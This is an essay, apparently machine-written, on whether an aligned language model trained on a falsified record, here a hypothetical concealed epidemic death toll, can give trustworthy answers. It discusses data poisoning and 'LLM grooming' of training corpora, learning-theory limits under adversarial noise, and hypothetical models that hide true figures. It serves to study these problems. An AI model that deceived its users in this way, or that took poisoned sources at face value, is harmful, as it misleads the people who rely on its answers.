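# Whether an aligned AI system trained on a distorted corpus can produce trustworthy outputs

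## What the question asks: alignment, distorted data and trustworthy answers

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that act as people want. Most AI systems that people now encounter are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model gets most of its knowledge from a corpus, a very large body of text that its developers collect and train it on. Alignment work deals mainly with a system's aims, but a system with good aims still needs correct information. The corpus may not supply it, because people make mistakes, leave things out and sometimes falsify the record. People disagree about how far good aims can make up for a distorted corpus, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

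In a hypothetical case, an epidemic kills 50,000 people in a country whose government controls the press. State outlets report a toll of 5,000 for months. Foreign papers copy the number, encyclopedias cite those papers, and censors delete posts in which nurses and undertakers describe something worse. A conscientious developer in another country later trains a model on this text, along with a great deal else. The model is assumed to be aligned. A user asks it how many people died in the epidemic.

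### How a model comes by its knowledge and its aims

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons (its "weights") to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model has built up internal representations of patterns, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the report's example, a model that has processed enough 19th-century romantic English verse can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them.

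A model learns facts the same way, by predicting text. If the phrase "the epidemic killed" appears many thousands of times in its training data, the model will predict better if it has stored the number that usually follows. If that number is nearly always 5,000, then 5,000 is the right prediction whatever the true death toll, because nothing in the training procedure checks the number against the world.

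A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. They also train it towards the answers that people prefer when comparing pairs, or that an AI system judges to fit a set of written principles better. Post-training gives the model its manner and its aims, to the extent that a program has aims.

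"Knowledge first, aims afterwards" is a simplification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so the later stages affect much more than tone. Still, if none of the later training examples covers the epidemic, the model must answer questions about it mostly from what it learned in pretraining.

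### Trying to do what people want

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined "aligned" narrowly, to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants it to do. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP. In one of his examples, a system goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The system is mistaken but still aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants. Better information about the user's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

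Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe this as splitting the problem into intent and competence. One advantage they see is that a system with the right intent will go wrong by mistake and not out of malice, which might rule out the most damaging kind of behaviour. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for a program to try to do something, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. Asking the system does not help much, since one would first need to know whether to trust its reply. The good intent of the model in the epidemic case is therefore an assumption that no one has a way to confirm.

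Other people use the word more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort its uses by what is supposed to be aligned, and to what. Under the use they call Task Reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in any respect. A well-known example is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which counts models that produce untruthful text as "not aligned with their users". Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, and a standard worry is the spread of misinformation. Only the use they call Takeover Avoidance is close to Christiano's, because it concerns what a system is working towards.

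Under either of the broader definitions, an aligned model cannot give the wrong toll in the epidemic case, even if its corpus was falsified. A model that answers "5,000" has fallen short of the best possible answer, so it is misaligned under Task Reliability. It has also passed on misinformation, so it fails Social Judiciousness. This conclusion follows entirely from the wording of the definitions. It gives the user no reason to believe the model's answer, and it doesn't help the developer decide whether to work on the model's aims or its data.

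Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a more general version of this complaint. If every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test independently. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where a court asks what a person could have known at the time and not just how things turned out. Großmann is also wary of defining misalignment by intention, because nobody can observe an intention directly and it is easy to decide after a disaster that it was unintended. That difficulty is small in the epidemic case, because the user already wanted the true number of deaths before the answer appeared.

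The narrow definition is more useful than the broader ones for finding out what a falsified corpus does to a well-meaning system. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, likewise treats "aligned" and "truthful" as different concepts. Some alignment researchers object that the narrow definition moves hard problems, such as keeping a helpful AI system from unintentionally corrupting people's values, out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they look less urgent. That is a fair worry about priorities, but it doesn't make the broader definitions more useful for studying the effects of a falsified corpus.

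### Four ways for a corpus to be wrong

Random error is the most familiar kind of distortion. One newspaper drops a zero from a death toll, another adds one, and a third gets the year wrong. Because these errors differ, the correct figure remains the most common in a large corpus, and each error stands out.

Honest shared error arises when a society believes something false and writes it down in good faith. A commenter on *Truthful AI* at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, gave the example of a 16th-century society whose AI system, built to assert what the society believed, would recommend leeches for a fever.

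A corpus can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is correct. Suppose that 50,000 people died, hospitals in the capital accurately recorded 5,000 of the deaths, and the rural provinces kept no register. A reader who adds up the available reports will arrive at a tenth of the true toll.

Coordinated falsehood occurs when people who want readers or models to reach a false conclusion make sure their false statements agree with each other. The state outlets in the epidemic case do this, and their censors also cause omission by deleting posts that disagree.

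Omission and coordinated falsehood are the hardest distortions to notice from inside the corpus, because a reader who has only the text can detect an error only when parts of the text conflict. Random slips conflict with the majority. An honest shared error usually leaves some conflict too, because nobody had a motive to tidy the record. Physicians who believed in leeches, for example, could still write down which of their patients died. Omission removes one side of the conflict, so nothing remains to contradict the capital's hospital figures. In a coordinated falsehood, the writers deliberately avoid conflict, which leaves many sources in agreement, ordinarily a sign of reliability. Neither distortion is necessarily impossible to notice, and how thorough a falsification can be in practice is part of the dispute.

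Jha and colleagues use one heading, Training Data Conservatism, for all undesirable behaviour that comes from biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data. A sloppy death register and a forged one both belong under it. That may be fine for most purposes, but the difference matters here because a forger, unlike a careless clerk, can find out which checks people use and prepare the forgery to pass them.

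### What makes an answer trustworthy

Evans and colleagues distinguish three properties that people conflate in everyday speech. An honest speaker says what he believes, a truthful speaker says what is true, and an undeluded speaker believes what is true. A model that learned the wrong toll of 5,000 and reports it is honest but neither truthful nor undeluded. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adopted a matching definition, under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. By that standard, reporting the wrong toll is not a lie. ("Believes" is shorthand for what a model asserts, reasons from and represents internally as true, and implies nothing about consciousness.) Evans and colleagues add that a falsehood a system picked up from misleading sources is probably not negligent either.

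All of this is about blame, which doesn't help the user who needed an accurate death toll. The word "truthful" can also mislead, because sources define it differently. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, "truthful" means that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call that honesty. A model could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still get the death toll wrong by a factor of ten.

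Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. A model that claims 80 per cent confidence on a hundred questions is well calibrated at that level if it gets about eighty right. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this contradicts official scientific or government bodies, as the epidemic case requires. The difficulty is finding that evidence, because a model can match its confidence to a false corpus instead of to the world.

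An answer is trustworthy if it is accurate or if its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. "About 50,000" is trustworthy, and so is "the official figure is 5,000, but the government controlled the press and the real toll may be several times higher", provided the doubt is about as strong as the facts warrant. A flat "5,000" is not, even if the system sincerely believes it. Honesty still matters, because a dishonest system can give accurate answers when they serve its aims, so one good answer is no assurance about the next.

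Philosophers also distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry takes this distinction from Annette Baier, for whom trust can be betrayed, while reliance on something like an alarm clock can only be disappointed. Whether a language model can be trusted in this sense or only relied on can stay open here. Philosophers largely agree that a trustworthy person must be both willing and competent to do what others trust them to do. Alignment in Christiano's sense concerns willingness, while a distorted corpus damages competence, and may do so in only one area. People usually trust someone to do a particular thing rather than everything, and a model with a falsified history of one epidemic could still be dependable on organic chemistry.

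### Good aims or bad, sound corpus or false

Willingness and competence can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. Each has its own expected reply to the user who asks for the toll:

| | Sound corpus | Falsified corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned model** | About 50,000, with a fair margin of error | 5,000, in good faith, unless the model detects that something is wrong |
| **Misaligned model** | Whatever figure suits its aims; it has learned the true one and may hide it | Whatever figure suits its aims; the only toll it has learned is 5,000 |

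The dispute is about the aligned model with the falsified corpus, and mainly about how much difference the "unless" makes. The other cases are useful for comparison. A misaligned model with a falsified corpus might give answers close to the truth, for instance if its aims led it to exaggerate death tolls that the corpus understated, but this would not be a reliable way to get accurate answers.

A user who sees only the reply "5,000" cannot tell which of three models produced it: an honest model repeating a forged record, a dishonest model concealing a sound one, or a dishonest model whose record is also forged. Better aims would fix only the second model. The first would still repeat the forged record, and the third would become honest but still have the wrong number. Anthropic similarly traces most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom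 needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

The table assumes that aims and data vary independently, which may be false. Two things are conceptually separable if we can imagine either without the other, and causally separable if we can change either in practice without changing the other. The light and heat of an old-fashioned bulb are conceptually separable, since we can imagine a bulb that shines without getting hot, but turning up the current increases both. Good aims and a sound corpus are clearly conceptually separable, as the epidemic case shows. Whether developers can separate them in practice is an empirical question.

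There is already some evidence that a training corpus can shape a model's aims as well as its knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) showed that training on synthetic text about misbehaving AI systems made models less aligned, and that increasing the share of text about well-behaved ones made them more aligned. A team at Anthropic trained Claude on generated documents that looked like ordinary pretraining text, including documents about the company's constitution and stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Alignment improved, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses. But the text in both experiments was about how AI systems behave, which is clearly relevant to how a model behaves. These results are far from showing that a false death toll in the corpus would corrupt a model's values.

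### Three positions and four questions

One position is that alignment cannot make up for bad data, because good aims do not supply evidence that the corpus lacks. There is a proof of this for the extreme case. The opposing position is that a capable aligned system can work out the truth despite bad data, because it is looking for the truth and a false account will conflict somewhere with the rest of what it has learned. A third position is that both sides wrongly assume data quality can be separated from values, since what a system learns as fact shapes what it values, and people's values determine what counts as good data.

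The three part on four questions:

- Does alignment training remove false beliefs that a model has already learned?
- Can a model tell true from false in its own training data?
- Does learning falsehoods change a model's values?
- Can outside evidence, or an admission of uncertainty, repair the answers?

Anyone who expects a capable model to see through the forged death toll must show either that the model can tell true from false or that outside help can make up for it if it can't. If learning the forged record also damaged the model's values, that would weaken both of the first two positions, because each assumes that the model in the epidemic case still has good values after training.

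## The case that alignment cannot make up for bad data

The case against relying on good aims fits into five lines:

1. A system's values determine what it aims at.
2. Given those aims, what it says about the world depends on what it believes.
3. Its beliefs come from its corpus.
4. An adversary can shape the corpus without touching the system's aims.
5. So good aims do not secure true answers.

The conclusion is only that alignment does not guarantee a correct answer. An aligned model might still give the right death toll for the epidemic if the forgers were careless or it guessed well. The stronger claim, that alignment makes no difference to the answer, requires a further assumption about how thorough the falsification is.

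### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if "aligned" has its narrow sense of trying to do what the user wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, says an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. But he expects an aligned system to decide when to ask its user a question by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. So values influence what a system finds out as well as what it does with what it knows, which will matter for the objection about truth.

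Premise 2 is fairly safe for an honest system, which says what it believes. It needs a small qualification, because a system can also relay a claim without believing it. When a chatbot summarises a pamphlet, for example, the accuracy of its answer depends on the pamphlet. Post-training also complicates the premise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how it rewards the outputs that people prefer, so a model could learn to say what its raters like, regardless of the information it has stored. This training would be little help in the epidemic case, because raters who have seen only the official toll will prefer 5,000.

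Premise 3 is true if "corpus" covers everything the model reads, including later training examples and search results. A model can draw conclusions that no document states. For example, it might infer that the official death toll is too low from records showing that crematoria in one province burned far more fuel than usual that winter. But that inference still depends on someone having written the records and on their having escaped deletion. A historian who doubts the official toll can travel to the province and count graves, whereas a language model has only the data people give it.

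Premise 4 makes two claims, that an adversary can shape the corpus and that the system's aims survive. An adversary doesn't need access to the developer to shape the corpus. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes two methods. In classical data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a dataset that the developer has curated. An attacker can instead flood public sources, such as web archives, with fabricated stories, which then enter the model in training or through retrieval. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", describes an apparent Russian attempt at it.

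However, placing text on the web is easier than changing models' answers, so evidence that an adversary can shape the corpus does not show that it can shape it enough to change those answers. Researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The sample was small, and plenty of independent reporting exists on Russia's claims about its war in Ukraine. A government that controls the only press with access to an epidemic has a much easier task, so the evidence on state media is a better guide to that case.

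The third position disputes whether the model's aims survive. The rest of the case makes the favorable assumption that they do, so if the model still goes wrong, bad aims cannot be the reason.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

Suppose a government has falsified the record of an epidemic so well that the text about it is the same whether 50,000 people died or 5,000. State outlets reported 5,000 deaths in either case, and if the toll was 50,000, censors removed every sign of it. If a developer trains a model with the same procedure in each of these worlds, the training data match, so the models match too, including in their alignment. Both models give the same answers with the same probabilities to a question about the death toll, even though the correct answer differs between the worlds.

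Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, makes this exact. Take the claim "more than 10,000 people died". The probability that it is true, given the corpus, is

P(true | corpus) = P(corpus | true) × P(true) / [P(corpus | true) × P(true) + P(corpus | false) × P(false)].

If the adversary has made the corpus equally likely whether the claim is true or false, then P(corpus | true) = P(corpus | false), and this term cancels from the top and bottom of Bayes' rule. Since P(true) and P(false) add up to 1, this leaves P(true | corpus) = P(true), meaning that the posterior equals the prior. A reader who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the toll was above 10,000 should still think so after reading every article on the subject.

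The consequence for a system that always answers yes or no follows in two lines. Let q be the probability that the model, trained on this corpus, says yes, more than 10,000 died. If 50,000 died, it is wrong with probability 1 − q. If 5,000 died, it is wrong with probability q. The two error rates sum to 1 for every value of q:

| How the model answers | Error rate if 50,000 died | Error rate if 5,000 died |
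|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the official toll | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts it nine times in ten | 90% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always rejects it | 0% | 100% |

A developer who cares a great deal about exposing cover-ups might train a model towards the bottom row, and one who fears spreading rumours might train it towards the top. Neither developer can change the sum, even with a bigger model or more reasoning time.

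Good aims still help a little here. If the prior probability that the official toll is false is 30 per cent, a model that always accepts the toll will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and any other policy does worse. A model that aims for accuracy will choose this policy if it can work it out, but a model with other aims might not. However, the 30 per cent figure comes from elsewhere, perhaps from what the model has read about how often governments that control the press understate disasters. If the adversary has falsified that record too, the best available policy becomes less accurate and the model cannot detect the change.

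The proof assumes that the corpus is equally likely in both worlds. Defenders of a capable aligned system deny this, arguing that a forged account will clash with other information the model has or come from sources there is reason to discount. Any such clue lowers the sum of the model's error rates in the two worlds, but only in proportion to how well it distinguishes them. Suppose that when 50,000 people die, a nurse's post escapes the censors one time in five, and that no such post ever appears when only 5,000 die. A model that outputs 50,000 if the corpus contains a post, and 5,000 otherwise, is wrong 80 per cent of the time if 50,000 died and never wrong if 5,000 died, so the sum falls from 100 per cent to 80.

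In general, the sum cannot fall below 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two worlds' corpora. This distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any one feature of the text, and in the nurse example it is 0.2. An imperfect forgery can therefore do most of the harm that a perfect one would. Even if real censors always leave traces, the value of those traces as evidence depends on how often they survive and how often they appear when nothing happened.

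### When the adversary controls only part of the data

A government that falsifies everything written about an epidemic is an extreme adversary. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li used the same kind of argument to study an adversary who controls only a share of the data. They used Leslie Valiant's mathematical model of learning, in which an algorithm receives labelled examples and must find a rule that classifies new cases with an error rate below some target e. Each example has the same fixed chance of being corrupt. The adversary who fills in the corrupt examples has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the algorithm's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can reliably reach an error rate below e once the corrupt share of the data reaches e/(1 + e).

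An invented medical example shows how the proof works. An algorithm must learn to tell epidemic deaths from other deaths. Fever always means the epidemic and injury always means another cause. Only one of two less common signs, rash and jaundice, marks the epidemic, and it is unclear which.

Suppose the true sign is rash, and that one epidemic death in nine shows a rash while the rest show fever. The adversary corrupts 10 per cent of the examples labelled "epidemic" by inserting jaundice cases. The algorithm then receives 80 per cent fever, 10 per cent rash and 10 per cent jaundice. If the true sign is jaundice, the adversary inserts rash cases instead, and the algorithm receives the same mix. The adversary treats the examples labelled "other" in the same way, so the data are identical under both rules and the algorithm has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies one epidemic death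 in nine, or about 11 per cent. Calling both signs "epidemic" doesn't help, because the algorithm then misclassifies one in nine of the other deaths.

If a share b of the data is corrupted, solving the formula for the error gives a minimum of b/(1 − b). One per cent corruption means at least about 1 per cent error, 10 per cent means about 11, and 20 per cent means 25. At one third, the minimum reaches 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. These figures apply to learners that settle on a fixed rule. In the rash example, a learner that tossed a fresh coin for every doubtful case would average half the error. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* restates the limit as holding for any nontrivial learning problem, regardless of the number of examples.

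These numbers are so bad because an adversary controls the noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts the adversarial setting with "benign" noise, in which each label flips independently with a probability below one half. Many efficient algorithms can tolerate benign noise after some modification. If 40 per cent of the rash cases are mislabelled at random, 60 per cent still have the right label, and with enough examples the majority becomes obvious. An adversary who can also choose which cases to insert can prevent such a majority from appearing.

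One-sided evidence makes learning even more vulnerable to corruption. Kearns and Li considered rules that require several conditions to hold at once, such as "fever and cough and recent travel". If an algorithm sees only positive examples of such a rule, the tolerable share of corruption falls below e/(n − 1), where e is the target error and n is the number of attributes recorded for each case. With 21 attributes and a target error of 10 per cent, an adversary needs to corrupt no more than half a per cent of the examples to keep the algorithm from reaching that target. A censored press is one-sided in a loosely similar way, since it prints reports that support the official account and suppresses those that count against it.

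The paper also contains a result that supports the other side. If less than e/4 of the examples are corrupted, and there are enough examples, a rule that disagrees with as few of them as possible will very probably have an error below e. A developer who managed to hold corruption to 2 per cent could therefore expect an error below 10 per cent from such a rule, whatever the adversary does, though finding the rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

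None of these numbers can be applied directly to language models. The theorem is about a learner that looks for one rule in cases marked "yes" or "no", and a pretraining corpus has no such marks. It is also a worst-case result. Kearns and Li chose the frequency of the doubtful signs to suit the adversary, and if nearly every epidemic death involved fever, the algorithm would do better than 11 per cent. Their learner also has no other information about rash or jaundice, while a language model has been trained on medical textbooks.

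The larger mismatch is between overall error and error on a single question. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work, including that of Kearns and Li, considers only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate. The government in the epidemic case wants one answer to be wrong, whatever the overall error rate. Text about that epidemic may be a millionth of the corpus, so even if nearly all of it were corrupted, the rates of corruption and error over the whole corpus would be close to zero. Conversely, a corpus in which 10 per cent of documents were false on scattered subjects might do little harm to any particular answer.

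The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong. It does extend the two-worlds proof by showing that an adversary who controls only a fraction of the data can create indistinguishable worlds, provided that fraction bears on a question for which honest evidence is scarce. *Learning from Untrusted Data* notes that the vast majority of theoretical results in machine learning assume that training data reliably reflects what the system is meant to learn. Without that assumption, more data and computation may not bring a learner closer to the truth.

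### A deceived thinker and an unbelieving teacher

Philosophers distinguished good faith from reliability before language models existed. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) imagine that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable without our knowing it. Everything seems to us just as it does now, and we reason just as carefully, but our beliefs about the world around us are mostly false. They ask whether those beliefs are still justified.

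Lehrer and Cohen were arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On that view, the demon's victims have unjustified beliefs. Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable because justification is "an evaluation of how well one has pursued one's epistemic goals", and the victims have pursued theirs as well as anyone could. A note to the paper credits this criticism to Cohen. The example became known as the new evil demon problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* covers the main reliabilist replies. Some reliabilists deny that the victims are justified. Others judge a process by how it performs in normal worlds, or in the believer's home world, rather than in the demon's.

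A user who wants a death toll does not need to settle that dispute. Both sides agree that the victims' beliefs are unreliable, and disagree only about whether to call them justified. A model that has weighed a forged record as carefully as possible may deserve to have its beliefs called justified, but the user still gets the wrong number.

Lehrer and Cohen also distinguish personal from verific justification. A belief has personal justification if it is probable given everything else the thinker accepts. It has verific justification if it is still probable after all the errors are removed from what the thinker accepts. In the epidemic case, a model that takes the outlets to be accurate may have personal justification for believing that the toll was 5,000. It lacks verific justification, because the support for that figure disappears once the false assumption about the outlets is removed.

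The model's answer is harder to justify than the beliefs of the demon's victims, though. Lehrer and Cohen think the victims are especially clearly justified when they have good reason to believe that nothing is deceiving them. Demons are improbable, but governments do hide death tolls, and any broad training corpus includes examples. If the corpus also shows that this government controls its press, answering "5,000" without qualification is more like carelessness than the sincere mistake of a demon's victim.

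By contrast, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who passes on knowledge she lacks. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* reproduces the case in full from Lackey's 2008 book. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds and believes, on religious faith, that evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey holds that they now know this, although their teacher neither knows nor believes it.

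Philosophers of testimony dispute Lackey's case. Paul Faulkner replies that someone earlier in the chain, such as the author of a book Stella consulted, did know the fact, and that the children's knowledge comes from that person. Robert Audi's worry, as Carter and Nickel apply it to a variant of the case, is that Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, so her word is an unsafe basis for knowledge. Carter and Nickel answer with a longer story in which a devout physicist observes a particle whose existence conflicts with his religion. Two devout colleagues replicate the result, and Stella teaches it to an advanced class. No one in the chain believes the result, but the laboratories worked and the checks were sound.

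Stella has good aims as a teacher but doesn't believe what she says, so her case shows that statements can be reliable without sincere belief. They can also be reliable without good will, since a cynical teacher who cared only about keeping his job could read out the same notes and be just as accurate. In the demon case, sincere and careful thinkers are wrong about nearly everything. Together, the cases show that sincerity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable statements. Faulkner's and Audi's objections fit this quite well, because both trace the children's position back to the books and the school. If someone replaced the books in Stella's library with forgeries, she would prepare her notes just as conscientiously and teach what was in the forgeries.

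### The objection that human values include truth

One objection is that an aligned system cannot misinform its users. People want true answers, so a system that gives them false ones fails to give them what they want and isn't fully aligned with their values.

Christiano accepts that a broader definition of alignment would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one for practical reasons. There is also no settled list of human values to appeal to. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticizes researchers in the field for rarely trying to define values and often falling back on ready-made sets such as "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless). That set includes honesty but not truth, though one could reasonably argue that helpfulness covers truth, since a wrong death toll is unhelpful.

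Suppose, then, that truth is among the values. A system that values the truth wants it and will take trouble to find it, but whether it succeeds also depends on the evidence and on the world. A doctor who cares deeply about her patients' health can still lose patients to a disease that nobody understands. Christiano makes a similar distinction using two terms from philosophy. A system is aligned *de dicto* if it is trying to do "what the user wants", under that description, and aligned *de re* if the particular thing it is trying to do is in fact what the user wants. The model that answers "5,000" is aligned *de dicto* because it is trying to report the true toll, but not *de re*, because the number it is trying to report is not the true toll. The objection needs the *de re* reading, but the argument in five lines uses the *de dicto* one.

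The two-worlds proof shows a problem with the *de re* reading, on which being right is part of being aligned. The models in the two worlds have identical weights and dispositions, yet on this reading the model is aligned if 5,000 people died and misaligned if 50,000 did. Examining the model could not reveal which it was, and further training of its values could not make the misaligned model aligned unless the training happened to supply the missing fact. Someone may still choose to use "aligned" this way, but they will then need another word for the property that developers can affect by working on a system's aims, and the same argument will apply to that property.

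The objection is partly right, because a system that values truth will behave differently from one that only avoids saying what it disbelieves. It won't treat agreement among many articles as conclusive when it knows that one ministry approved them all. If the user will accept an answer other than yes or no, it can report its 30 per cent suspicion. The result about the sum of error rates then no longer applies, because it covers only systems that always commit to an answer. A model that could easily have reported its suspicion but instead stated the official figure as fact has a defect in its values as well as in its data.

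Valuing truth also gives a system a reason to look for evidence that would distinguish the two worlds, such as burial records, satellite photographs of cemeteries or the accounts of people who left the country. If the government has not tampered with those sources, what they show will be more likely in one world than in the other, and the model can improve on its prior. If the government has doctored the burial records too, they will be the same in both worlds, and a model that values truth enough to check them will still be left with its prior of 30 per cent.

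## The case that a capable aligned system can see through bad data

A government that doctors its burial records to hide an epidemic may still leave evidence of the deaths in other records. If the epidemic killed 50,000 people one winter, most of them old, the state would stop paying tens of thousands of pensions, and the saving would appear in a budget. Life insurers would pay more claims, and unusually many flats would come up for sale. A censor looking for posts about the epidemic could easily miss these records because they don't mention it.

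People who expect a capable aligned system to see through bad data rely on leftovers like these. They can accept the two-worlds proof, but they doubt that anyone has ever falsified a real corpus as completely as it requires. True statements by people who never met tend to fit together because they stem from the same events, whereas a false statement fits only the facts its author thought to adjust. A model trained on far more text than any person could read is well placed to detect the inconsistencies, and if it is aligned to give its user the true toll, it has a reason to look for them.

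### Why one lie leads to another

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this coherence argument about human liars in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). He imagines handing a geologist a pebble and claiming that it came from a beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might recognize the lie at once because the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or too rough to have spent time in the surf. A liar who doesn't know geology can't predict which feature will expose the lie. In another example, a man falsely says he was on a business trip. He has to invent a confidential client, then claim that his boss is out of the office when his listener offers to phone. Each lie he adds to support the last gives the listener something else to check.

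Yudkowsky says that some lies are never found out, and that many connections between facts are too weak to help detect them. For example, a penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell by observing the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. His pebble example was also weaker than he thought. In a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), he supposed that a geologist could catch someone passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble, but a geologist replied in the comments that most driveway pebbles come from beaches. So even if facts are connected in general, a particular lie may leave no visible trace.

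The geologist also has the pebble itself, whereas a language model has only descriptions of pebbles, and a forger can change a description more easily than a stone. When Yudkowsky wonders how many lies a superintelligence could uncover, he imagines it scanning the whole Earth, including people's brains, which contains much more evidence than a training corpus. The argument applies to language models only where the traces of an event were recorded in text, as they were in the pension tables.

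A mismatch also doesn't show which side is wrong. Pension payments might have dropped because 50,000 people died, or because the office removed thousands of fraudulent claimants that year. The insurance claims help decide between these explanations, since a purge of the pension rolls would not have affected them. A reader therefore needs several independent traces.

### Twelve articles against three

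Suppose a reader finds fifteen articles about the epidemic. Twelve give the low toll of 5,000 and three contradict it. Each source is right 70 per cent of the time on questions like this, and before reading them the reader thought the low toll was as likely to be true as false.

It is easiest to apply Bayes' theorem here in terms of odds. An article that gives the low toll is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to appear if the low toll is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. An article that denies the low toll multiplies them by 3/7. If all fifteen sources are independent, the odds for the low toll are

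(7/3)^12 × (3/7)^3 = (7/3)^9,

or about 2,050 to 1.

Now suppose the twelve articles are copies of one source. The first still counts, but the other eleven add nothing, because they would match the first whether or not it was true. The odds become (7/3)^1 × (3/7)^3 = (7/3)^-2, which is 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent. If the one source is a ministry that would have announced 5,000 deaths whatever happened, even the first article adds nothing, and only the three denials count.

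| What the twelve articles are | Odds for the low toll | Probability of the low toll |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent sources | about 2,050 to 1 | 99.95% |
| Copies of one ordinary source | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| Copies of a ministry that would say 5,000 regardless | 27 to 343 | 7% |

The articles are the same in every row, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether the reader can detect coordination.

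Even a slight initial suspicion that the articles are copies can make a difference. Suppose the twelve articles all appeared in the country's own press and the three denials appeared abroad. If twelve independent sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, all twelve will be right only about 1.4 per cent of the time, and usually three or four will be wrong. Copies always agree, so the unanimity of the domestic press is evidence of copying. A reader who initially gave a 1 per cent chance that the twelve were copies of one ordinary source should raise it to about 77 per cent after seeing all fifteen articles, and should put the probability of the low toll at about 35 per cent. This depends on the sources being fairly unreliable. If each were right 99 per cent of the time, twelve independent ones would all be right 89 per cent of the time, and their agreement would be no cause for suspicion.

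Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generated with its language model, Grok. Both have an entry on an Indian power station that includes the phrase "Commissioned on 1996". Two independent writers could easily give the same year, but they would be unlikely to make the same grammatical error. The error is therefore evidence that the text came from Wikipedia, even though the Grokipedia entry carried no notice crediting it. Similarly, twelve articles that misspell a hospital's name in the same way probably have a common source.

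Some experimental evidence suggests that models can pick up on how reliable a source is. For example, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found a small effect using artificial source tags.

### What a few trusted records can do

In the example, finding the copies helps because three independent articles remain. A reader may instead face a large set of records, most of them forged, with no obvious sign of which ones. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant studied this situation in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017).

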